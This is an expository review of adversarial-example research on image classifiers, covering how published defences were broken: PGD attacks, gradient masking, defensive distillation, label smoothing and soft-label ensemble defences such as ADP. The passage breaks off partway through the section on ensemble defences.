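# Do ensembles trained with soft labels stay robust when the attack targets the whole ensemble?

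## Adversarial examples, soft labels, ensembles and masked gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual setting is image classification, where a neural network takes a picture's pixel values and returns one class from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and image they tested, they could compute a change that a person would hardly notice but that made the network misclassify the image. Defending against such changes has proved difficult, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues noted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most published defences had been weakly evaluated.

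Some defences train several classifiers on soft labels, which give some probability to the wrong classes, and combine their predictions. These defences often do well against attacks not designed to defeat them, but it is less clear how robust they remain when an attacker targets the whole ensemble.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Let $x$ be an image with correct class $y$. An adversarial example is any image $x'$ that the classifier gets wrong and that lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Two distances are common:

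$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i|x'_i-x_i|,\qquad \|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}.$$

The first, written l-infinity, limits the change to each pixel value. The standard limit is 8/255, which some papers write as 0.031. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by at most 8 steps. The second distance, l2, limits the total length of the change, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels. The two limits are not interchangeable. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74.

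Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not have to respect either limit, but point out that a classifier that fails under these narrow rules will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights and gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming this by default, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. The defence may still draw fresh random numbers for each input, in which case the attacker knows their distribution but cannot predict their values.

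### How the standard attack works

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. An attacker turns this around, leaving the weights alone and adjusting the image to raise the loss. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the common yardstick. For the l-infinity limit, one step is

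$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. The attack keeps only the sign and moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value that has left the allowed range. For an l2 limit, the attacker scales the gradient to unit length instead of taking signs. The attack usually starts from a random point in the allowed region and runs for tens to thousands of steps.

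Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also used PGD for adversarial training, a defence in which the network learns from images perturbed by PGD, so that it minimises the worst loss the attack can find. Adversarial training has held up far better than most other defences and is the natural baseline for an ensemble defence.

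PGD needs a loss to climb, and two are usual. Write $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$, the raw score before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities $p_k$. The cross-entropy loss is the one most networks train on, and the margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad L_{\mathrm{margin}}=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y.$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy has no such threshold, and it has a numerical weakness that matters for any defence that alters a network's confidence. Its gradient is

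$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CE}}=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the network is nearly certain, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the factors in front of the gradients shrink towards zero. Finite-precision arithmetic may round the whole expression to exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and PGD achieved little. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which does not change the classifier's decisions, the same attack measured the defence's robustness much more accurately.

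### Two meanings of "soft"

The literature uses "soft" both for what a classifier learns from and for what it puts out. An ordinary training label is hard: it gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to the rest. A soft label spreads the probability out. The simplest recipe is label smoothing, from *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). With $K$ classes and a smoothing weight $s$, the target for class $k$ becomes

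$$q'(k)=(1-s)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y]+\frac{s}{K}.$$

The original experiments used 1,000 classes and $s=0.1$, so the correct class received 0.9001 and each of the others 0.0001. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the rest grows. With the smoothed label, the loss is lowest at a finite gap, here $\ln(0.9001/0.0001)$, or about 9.1. Smoothing therefore limits confidence on the training images, but the formula does not include the images around them, where adversarial examples lie.

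Soft labels can also come from another network. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small "student" network on the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". To make those probabilities informative they added a temperature $T$ to the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Logits of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of roughly 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at the default temperature of 1. At a temperature of 5, the same logits give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes stays the same, but the student can learn which wrong classes the teacher gives more probability. The student is trained at the high temperature and then used at $T=1$.

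The other meaning concerns a classifier's output. A soft prediction is the set of probabilities or scores that a classifier produces before they are reduced to a single class. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses "soft-label prediction" in this sense, and the members of such an ensemble may well have been trained on hard labels. The two meanings overlap in the work of Hinton and colleagues, who also averaged an ensemble's soft predictions and used the result as soft labels for a single student.

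### Four ways to combine the members

An ensemble consists of $M$ classifiers, called its members, and a combination rule. Let $z_m(x)$ be the logits of member $m$, $p_m(x)$ its probabilities and $c_m(x)$ the class it chooses. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) writes averaged probabilities, averaged logits and majority voting as one formula, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{ens}(z_m(x))$. Here $\mathrm{ens}$ is the softmax for averaged probabilities, leaves the logits unchanged for averaged logits, and converts them to a single vote for $c_m(x)$ for majority voting. Some defences instead pick one member at random for each input.

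The rule for combining the members' outputs can decide whether an attack succeeds. For example, if three members have margins of +2, +2 and −5 on an image in a two-class problem, two are right and one is confidently wrong. A majority vote gives the right class, but averaging the margins gives −1/3 and therefore the wrong class.

| Combination rule | Class returned | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
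| Averaged probabilities | $\arg\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(x)_k$ | Right: the correct class averages 0.59 |
| Averaged logits | $\arg\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m z_m(x)_k$ | Wrong: the average margin is −0.33 |
| Majority vote | $\arg\max_k \sum_m \mathbf{1}[c_m(x)=k]$ | Right, by two votes to one |
| Random member | $c_m(x)$, with $m$ drawn uniformly | Wrong one time in three |

Averaging probabilities limits the influence of any single member because each probability lies between 0 and 1, whereas logits are unbounded. One member can still outweigh the others when probabilities are averaged. With margins of +0.2, +0.2 and −5, the correct class averages only 0.37, so the ensemble is wrong although two of its three members are right.

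### Why an ensemble might help, and what that assumes

Ensemble defences are meant to force an attacker to fool several members at once. Suppose a change to an image fools each of five members independently with probability 0.2. A majority vote then fails only if three or more members are fooled, which has a probability of about 0.06.

The independence assumed in this sum is doubtful. Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial example", built such examples for one handwritten-digit network and fed them to another with smaller layers. The second network got 20.3% of them wrong, while larger random noise caused it no errors. When the examples were built for the second network, the first got 6.6% wrong. The networks shared some weaknesses but far from all of them, which leaves an ensemble some room to help.

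A theorem in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives a reason to expect classifiers to share adversarial changes. It assumes that a generator function produces the images from random inputs. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of those images, the guarantee that some small change fools both is only $2\delta$ weaker than the guarantee for one. Accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so under this model they should share adversarial changes. Real photographs may not fit the model, and the theorem does not rule out ensemble members that share fewer weaknesses than usual.

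The sum above also assumes that the change is fixed in advance, but an attacker who can see the combined output can search for a change that works. Even if most points that fool one member don't fool the others, the attack can succeed as long as the allowed region contains one point where the combined decision is wrong.

Under some rules for combining members' outputs, an attacker can fool the ensemble without fooling most of its members. Devvrit and colleagues summed the logits of three adversarially trained networks and attacked the sum on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The ensemble's robust accuracy, the share of attacked test images it still classified correctly, was 51.9%. On the same images, two of the members scored 65.5% and 66.8% by themselves, but the third scored only 48.8%, and its logits pulled the sum towards the wrong class.

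### When the gradient misleads

Every attack described so far follows gradients, so a defence can appear strong merely because its gradients don't lead to the adversarial examples that exist nearby. This is called gradient masking. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which gives nearest-neighbour classifiers as an example. These copy the label of the closest stored image, so their output has no slope to follow.

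In the same work, the researchers took a classifier trained on adversarial examples with changes of 0.15 and attacked it with changes of 0.3. Examples computed on the classifier itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples computed on a substitute network trained to imitate it succeeded 38.54% of the time. Direct access to a model should never make an attack less effective, so the lower figure must reflect a bad gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) offers an explanation for cases like this. Training against single-step attacks can leave a network with a loss that a straight-line approximation no longer describes, so the single step goes in the wrong direction.

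*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can mask gradients, two of which arise naturally in ensembles. Gradients are "shattered" when a step of the computation has no useful derivative. Majority voting is such a step, because a tiny change to a pixel almost never flips a vote, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere. Gradients are "stochastic" when the defence makes random choices at test time, as an ensemble does when it picks one member at random for each input. The third form, vanishing or exploding gradients, occurs in very deep computations. Of nine defences at a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness, seven relied on such masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially.

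Ensembles that average soft predictions can also mask their gradients. Yu and colleagues note that the softmax inside each member can flatten its gradient, and that designers often train members to have gradients that point in different directions. These gradients partly cancel when added together, which leaves the attacker with a small or inaccurate signal even though adversarial examples still exist.

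### What a failed attack is worth

In a transferred attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model or ensemble member, then tries them on another model or the whole ensemble. This is useful against masking because the attacker does not use the masked gradient, but resisting such an attack is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, observe that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they cannot refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

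An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs for the specific defence, knowing how it works. Against an ensemble, this means attacking the combined output through a loss that suits the combination rule. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. But even an adaptive attack can only ever give an upper bound. For any attack $A$,

$$\Pr[\text{every allowed } x' \text{ is classified correctly}]\;\le\;\Pr[A(x)\text{ is classified correctly}].$$

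A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check, but a failed attack rules out only the images it tried. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings. That allows up to about $10^{3780}$ different images, of which a long PGD run tries perhaps a thousand. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness, and few defences have one.

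Since designers tend to tune attacks on their own defences badly, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings to choose:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a rescaled margin loss, run once for each of nine wrong classes as the target.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses into another class, again with nine targets.
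- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the model's outputs, with 5,000 queries.

The gradient attacks run for 100 steps each. The rescaled loss divides the margin by another difference between logits. Its basic form is $-(z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i)/(z_{(1)}-z_{(3)})$, where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so inflated confidence cannot shrink the loss's gradient toward zero, as it can with cross-entropy.

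Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They are right to present AutoAttack as a minimum test, because Tramèr and colleagues attacked four of the same defences by hand and completely broke two whose accuracy AutoAttack had only partly reduced.

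Random defences call for one more tool. If $f_r(x)$ is the output of a classifier with internal random draw $r$, a single gradient reflects a single draw and may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation averages across draws before each step:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)]=\mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x f_r(x)]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

For an ensemble that picks a member at random, $r$ is the index of the chosen member. The attacker can therefore average over all $M$ members exactly instead of sampling, and the expected soft prediction is the same as that of an ensemble that averages probabilities. The two ensembles' decisions still differ, because an image that fools the average may fool only some members, and the attack on the random ensemble then works on some tries and fails on others.

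## Soft labels in a single network: defensive distillation and label smoothing

An ensemble trained on soft labels differs from an ordinary classifier in its labels and in that it combines several networks, so we can't tell from a good score which difference produced it. Defensive distillation and label smoothing use soft labels in a single network, so we can use them to study the effect of the labels alone. Both defences seemed to stop standard attacks but failed once attackers changed how they searched for adversarial examples.

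### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the teacher-student method of Hinton and colleagues as a defence. Hinton's group wanted a smaller network, but here the student has the same architecture as the teacher. The teacher trains on hard labels at a high temperature $T$, and the student trains on the teacher's probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the student's temperature is set back to 1.

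Papernot and colleagues reasoned that hard labels make a network too certain. A badly written 7 may look much like a 1, and a soft label of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1" records this resemblance, which a hard label omits. They expected a student trained on soft labels to change its output more gradually around the training images, which would give an attacker less to exploit.

They tested this with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. It uses the network's gradients to pick the pixels that best push the image towards a chosen wrong class. It stops if it hasn't succeeded after changing 112 of the 784 input values in an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each network, they tried to turn each of 100 images into all nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts.

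| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, $T=1$ | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, $T=5$ | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, $T=20$ | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, $T=100$ | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature, so the defence looked almost free.

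The row for $T=1$ comes closest to isolating the soft labels. That student learned from its teacher's probabilities, with the temperature kept at 1 during and after training. The attack worked nearly as often as before on MNIST and slightly more often on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues also trained an MNIST network on smoothed labels that gave the correct class 0.9, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. They attributed the difference from defensive distillation to the teacher's probabilities, which show which classes resemble each other. But the student at $T=1$ also learned from such probabilities, though sharper ones, and gained little, so the change of temperature is the likelier cause.

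### Why the gradient vanished

Papernot and colleagues supported the method with a formula for how strongly each probability reacts to each pixel value:

$$\nabla_x p_i=\frac{p_i}{T}\Big(\nabla_x z_i-\sum_l p_l\,\nabla_x z_l\Big).$$

If the logits stay fixed, a higher temperature makes the derivative smaller. They argued that the student keeps this low sensitivity when the temperature returns to 1, because its weights do not change.

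However, the logits grow with the training temperature. The softmax receives $z/T$ during training, so a student trained at $T=100$ has to produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this on MNIST. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a network distilled at $T=100$.

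If an ordinary ten-class network's correct logit is 5 higher than each of the others, the correct class gets a probability of about 0.94. The factor $p_y-1$ in the cross-entropy gradient is then about −0.06, which is small but large enough for an attacker to use. To give the same probabilities at $T=100$, the student's logits must differ by 500. At $T=1$, that gap gives each wrong class a probability of about $10^{-217}$. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot store a positive number much below $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds every factor in the gradient to zero.

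Papernot and colleagues found that the average gradient of the network distilled at $T=100$ was below $10^{-40}$ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. They took this as evidence that the distilled network was smooth. But near a decision boundary, where two classes have similar probabilities, the gradient does not round to zero, and the distilled network's probabilities change about 100 times faster at $T=1$ than they did at the training temperature. The network is flat over most of the input space and extremely steep in a thin band around each boundary, so a tiny gradient at an input doesn't show how far away the boundary is.

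### How Carlini and Wagner got past it

Papernot and colleagues had written that an attacker who knew about the distillation would have no clear way to exploit it. Carlini and Wagner exploited it with two small changes to the attack. They divided the logits by $T$, computing the gradient of $\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$ instead of $\mathrm{softmax}(z)$, which brings the logits back to their usual size, and they slightly changed how the attack chose pixels. Its success rate on the MNIST network distilled at $T=100$ rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, and it changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed slightly more pixels. The comparison gives no sign that distillation helped, but they caution that it does not prove distillation made the network easier to attack, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

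The pixel-picking attack also fails here when it uses the logits directly, as it was first designed to do. Carlini and Wagner explain that this version gives every logit equal weight, including those of classes so improbable that a change from −100 to −90 makes no practical difference. Distillation magnifies all changes in the logits, and the irrelevant ones obscure the useful ones.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then designed an attack around the one comparison between logits that decides the outcome. For a target class $t$, it looks for the image $x'$ that minimises

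$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive until the target has the highest logit, and a search over the constant $c$ balances the two. The number $\kappa$ sets the margin by which the target's logit must exceed the next highest. A difference between logits keeps a usable gradient however large the logits are. On ordinary MNIST networks with no defence, the attack reached a random target class for every image, but an otherwise identical attack that used differences between probabilities did so for only 44%.

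Carlini and Wagner's attack reached the target class for every image on networks distilled at $T=100$, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They counted a success however large the change was, so robustness has to be judged by the size of the change. For a random target class, distillation raised the average l2 change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They call the benefit marginal, which slightly understates it on CIFAR-10, where the attack needed almost twice the distance. Still, their l-infinity attack needed an average change of only 0.023 (about 6/255) on the distilled CIFAR-10 network, which is within the standard limit of 8/255.

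Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST students at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. The distance the new attack needed was practically uncorrelated with temperature (correlation −0.05).

Carlini and Wagner also tested a distilled MNIST network without using its gradients, by computing adversarial examples on an ordinary network and trying them on the distilled one. Examples that only just fooled the ordinary network often failed on the distilled one, but all of them transferred when the attack's confidence parameter was raised to $\kappa=40$. Between two ordinary networks, $\kappa=20$ was enough for nearly all examples to transfer. The distilled network was somewhat better at resisting low-confidence transferred examples, so an evaluation that used only those would have overrated its robustness.

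*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler gradient attacks, without the elaborate search, also get past distillation if they aim at a particular wrong class. The cross-entropy gradient may explain why. An attacker who lowers $-\log p_t$ multiplies the gradient of the target's logit by $p_t-1$. This factor is close to −1 when the network is certain of another class, so it does not vanish, provided the software takes the logarithm without first rounding $p_t$ to zero.

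Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distilled networks also resist the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step along the signs of the gradient. Dividing the logits by $T$ does not make this attack succeed, and Carlini and Wagner say that they do not know why. Stronger attacks succeed on networks trained in the same way, so this resistance does not show that distilled networks are robust. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant to prevent this.

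### Label smoothing puts a ceiling on the margin

Label smoothing involves no teacher and no temperature, and its effect on the logits is the reverse of distillation's. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, worked out the effect from the loss. Let $M_i=z_y-z_i$ be the gap between the correct logit and that of a wrong class $i$, so that the margin is the smallest of these gaps. With $K$ classes and a smoothing weight $s$, the loss becomes

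$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{-M_i}\Big)+\frac{s}{K}\sum_{i\neq y}M_i .$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which falls ever more slowly as the gaps widen. The second comes from the smoothing and grows in proportion to the gaps, so beyond a certain point wider gaps raise the loss. That point is where the derivative with respect to each gap is zero:

$$\frac{s}{K}=\frac{e^{-M_u}}{1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{-M_i}} .$$

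The right-hand side is the probability of class $u$, so training pushes every wrong class towards a probability of exactly $s/K$. If all the gaps equal the same number $m$, the condition becomes

$$m=\ln\Big(1+\frac{K(1-s)}{s}\Big).$$

For ten classes, a smoothing weight of 0.1 gives $m=\ln 91$, or about 4.5. A weight of 0.9 gives the correct class a probability of 0.19 and each of the others 0.09, so $m=\ln 2.11$, or about 0.75. The networks Fu and colleagues trained came close to these values. Their logits ran from roughly −0.55 to 4.5 with a weight of 0.1 and from −0.08 to 0.7 with a weight of 0.9, compared with −5 to 15 for hard labels.

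A small margin might suggest that the network is easy to fool, since the correct class is barely ahead. It might equally suggest a calm, smooth network that is hard to fool. Neither follows. The decision depends only on the sign of the margin $M$, and the distance to the boundary depends on how quickly $M$ falls as the image changes. If $M$ behaves roughly like a straight line near the image, the l-infinity change needed to bring it to zero is

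$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{M}{\|\nabla_x M\|_1},$$

where the denominator adds up the absolute values of the gradient. A margin of 4.5 with a gradient of 450 gives 0.01, and so does a margin of 0.75 with a gradient of 75. Dividing all logits by six shrinks both numbers and leaves the boundary exactly where it was. Smoothing can move the boundary only if it also changes the shape of the function the network learns, and the formula for $m$ does not determine that shape.

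The size of the logits matters when networks are combined. In an ensemble that averages logits, a student distilled at $T=100$ would outweigh almost any ordinary member, while a member smoothed at 0.9 would have very little influence. If the ensemble averages probabilities instead, the distilled student's probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that its output is practically a hard vote, which masks its gradient.

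### What stronger attacks did to label smoothing

Fu and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with different smoothing weights and attacked it with PGD at 8/255. The attack began to fail noticeably above a weight of about 0.3 and failed most often at 0.9, so they used 0.9 from then on. They compared that network with two adversarially trained ones. One followed the recipe of Mądry and colleagues, and the other used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against the stability of the network's predictions.

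| Attack at 8/255 | Label smoothing, 0.9 | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 94.74% | 86.83% | 84.92% |
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 67.17% | 56.88% | 64.87% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% | 56.12% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
| PGD on the margin loss, 20 steps | 74.10% | 50.73% | 53.69% |
| Multi-targeted | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
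| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
| Output-diversified starts | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |

Label smoothing is much less robust than adversarial training under the three attacks in the last rows, although it scores about 20 percentage points higher in the PGD rows, with better clean accuracy and little extra computation. The multi-targeted attack restarts 18 times and aims at different wrong classes. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Output-diversified initialisation first moves the image to a point where the logits are different, then runs PGD from there, with 20 restarts. Between 20-step PGD and the worst of these attacks, the adversarially trained networks lost only about two percentage points, while the smoothed network lost all but 0.15% of its accuracy.

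The smoothed network's PGD results also call for caution, because its accuracy rose from 64% to 75% when the attack went from 10 steps to 20, and even a single step did more damage than 20. Fu and colleagues used smaller steps when they used more of them. They suspect this explains the rise, since a large step can carry the attack out of an area with misleading gradients where small steps get stuck. On a network whose gradient points the right way, more and finer steps should help the attacker or make little difference, as they did on the adversarially trained networks.

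Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss made almost no difference (74.8% against 74.1%). The attack therefore fails for a different reason than it did against distillation, where the result depended on the choice of loss. With a correct-class probability of 0.19, the factor $p_y-1$ is −0.81, so the softmax does not shrink the gradient to near zero. The gradient is large enough to use, but it points the attack in the wrong direction.

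The attack's starting point matters for the same reason. When Fu and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's original attack with an l2 limit of 140/255, the smoothed network kept 37.83% accuracy if the search began at the image itself, but only 8.49% if it began at a black image. For the network trained with Mądry and colleagues' recipe, the figures were 43.14% and 42.12%.

In the most telling test, Fu and colleagues ran PGD on a network trained normally, without smoothing, and tested the other networks on the resulting images. The smoothed network classified 8.15% of them correctly, while both adversarially trained networks stayed above 85%. An attack made without access to the smoothed network's weights thus reduced its accuracy far more than 20-step PGD with full access to them, a clear sign of gradient masking.

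The reason smoothing misdirects the gradient is still unclear. Fu and colleagues offer a one-dimensional sketch in which smaller logits increase the distance between the points where two classes tie. As shown above, shrinking the logits alone would leave those points in place, so they assume the change of shape that the sketch is supposed to explain. They acknowledge that they did not find the cause. They conclude that smoothing brings no real robustness, yet still recommend it for those who need a modest defence quickly and with little computation. That advice is hard to reconcile with their own transfer test, since an attacker can train an ordinary network with just as little computation.

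### The case for smaller gradients

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, had argued that the benefit was real. They show that training on smoothed labels amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on gaps between logits, which agrees with the derivation above. They add that smoothing also brings the gradients of the different logits closer together. By their reckoning, a one-step attack on class $j$ succeeds only if

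$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{1}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_j\|_1},$$

so a smaller difference between gradients forces the attacker to make a larger change.

The formula's numerator should be the gap $z_y-z_j$ instead of 1, because in a linear approximation the attack has to close that gap. Smoothing shrinks both the gap and the gradient, so it makes the attack harder only if the gradient shrinks by a larger factor. Goibert and Dohmatob plot smaller gradients for a smoothed linear classifier on MNIST, but the plot alone does not show whether the ratio of gap to gradient increased.

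A better argument for label smoothing comes from an artificial problem in which two classes follow bell-shaped distributions and the classifier is linear. The strongest attack on a linear classifier has an exact formula, so misleading gradients can't distort the result. In that setting, a version of smoothing that moves probability to the least likely class gave better accuracy under attack than the classifier that is optimal on clean data, especially with little smoothing. Soft labels can therefore improve a decision boundary, but whether they do so in a deep network has to be tested experimentally.

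Their experiments on real images do not settle that. With standard smoothing on a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under a one-step attack of size 0.05 (about 13/255) rose from 25.4% to 38.9% as the smoothing weight increased from 0.005 to 0.4. At size 0.2, accuracy was about 10 to 12% for every weight, which is close to chance. They report that smoothing often beat adversarial training, but they trained the adversarial networks only against three-step PGD and did not make the comparison on the larger CIFAR-10 network. They concede in a footnote that they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for too few iterations on two of the set-ups and that more would have broken the models.

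Fu and colleagues used different networks and smoothing weights, so their results do not refute every one of these experiments. But they show that a smoothed network can do well on one-step attacks and short PGD runs while having almost no robustness at 8/255. Goibert and Dohmatob relied largely on attacks of this kind, so their scores cannot show whether smoothing moved the decision boundary farther from the inputs or only made the gradient less useful to the attack.

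### Masking on purpose

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, designed a training method called Mask-AT to produce false robustness. It adds random noise of up to several times the permitted change to each training image, takes one gradient step, clips the total change back to the permitted 8/255, and trains the network on the resulting image with smoothed labels.

The method allows the smoothing to vary while everything else stays the same. Without smoothing, 20-step PGD reduced a CIFAR-10 network trained with the largest noise to 0% accuracy, so the noise and the single step had not hidden the network's weakness from the attack. As the smoothing weight increased to 0.75, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 75%. Accuracy on clean images stayed high throughout.

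To find out how much of this was real, Naseer and colleagues built an attack that borrows directions from a second network without masked gradients, called the surrogate. Let $f$ be the logits of the network under attack and $h$ those of the surrogate. The attack takes PGD steps that raise

$$-\log\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f(x')\circ h(x')}{\|f(x')\|_2}\right)_{\!y}+\log\frac{e^{S(f(x'),h(x'))}}{e^{S(f(x),f(x'))}+e^{S(f(x'),h(x'))}} .$$

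Here $\circ$ multiplies two lists of logits entry by entry, and $S$ measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The first term is cross-entropy with the logits rescaled by the surrogate's. The second term rewards changes that move the network's output away from its output on the original image and towards the surrogate's output on the altered image.

On a larger Mask-AT network, accuracy was 74.5% under 20-step PGD and 72.9% under 100 steps. The guided attack reduced it to 41.2% after 10 steps, 34.7% after 20 and 29.7% after 50. Accuracy was still falling, so 29.7% probably overstates the network's robustness. On CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 41.2% under 20-step PGD to 1.6% under the guided attack. Two published defences that train with heavily smoothed labels showed the same pattern. The accuracy of one of them, feature scattering,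 fell from 70.5% to 40.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.9% to 1.1% on CIFAR-100.

Naseer and colleagues attribute the masking to smoothed labels, which they say weaken the gradients that train the network and so leave the loss flat only near the training images. Their proof does not establish this mechanism, because it compares gradients with respect to the logits during training, whereas an attacker needs gradients with respect to the image. Their experiment is stronger evidence than the proof. With the rest of the recipe fixed, smoothing alone changed the robustness measured with PGD from none to apparently excellent.

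The masking also depends on the training method. Replacing the single step in training with ten, which amounts to ordinary adversarial training with smoothed labels, removed most of it. In a separate comparison, a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues with a smoothing weight of 0.5 scored 46.8% under 100-step PGD and 44.7% under the guided attack.

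## Ensembles trained for diversity, and an attack that reweights their members

Softened labels gave a single network little lasting robustness, so if an ensemble trained on them stays robust, it is probably because of how its members work together. Combining defences is not enough on its own, since Warren He and colleagues reported in 2017 that combining weak defences did not produce a strong one, and Tramèr and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020 after attacking three ensemble defences.

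Some designers therefore train the members jointly, so that an altered image that fools one member is unlikely to fool the rest. ADP, GAL, TRS and DVERGE, which appeared between 2019 and 2021, are the best-known defences of this type. All four average the members' probabilities.

### How the four defences make members disagree

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) comes closest to training on soft labels. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) looked at the probabilities that members give to the wrong classes, since an attacker can push an image towards these classes. They reasoned that an adversarial example for one member should transfer less easily to another if the members favour different wrong classes.

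To measure this, they remove the correct class from each member's prediction and scale the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $P$. With $\bar p$ for the averaged prediction and $H$ for entropy, which is larger the more evenly a prediction is spread, training minimises

$$-\sum_m \log p_m(x)_y-\alpha H(\bar p)-\beta\log\det(P^\top P).$$

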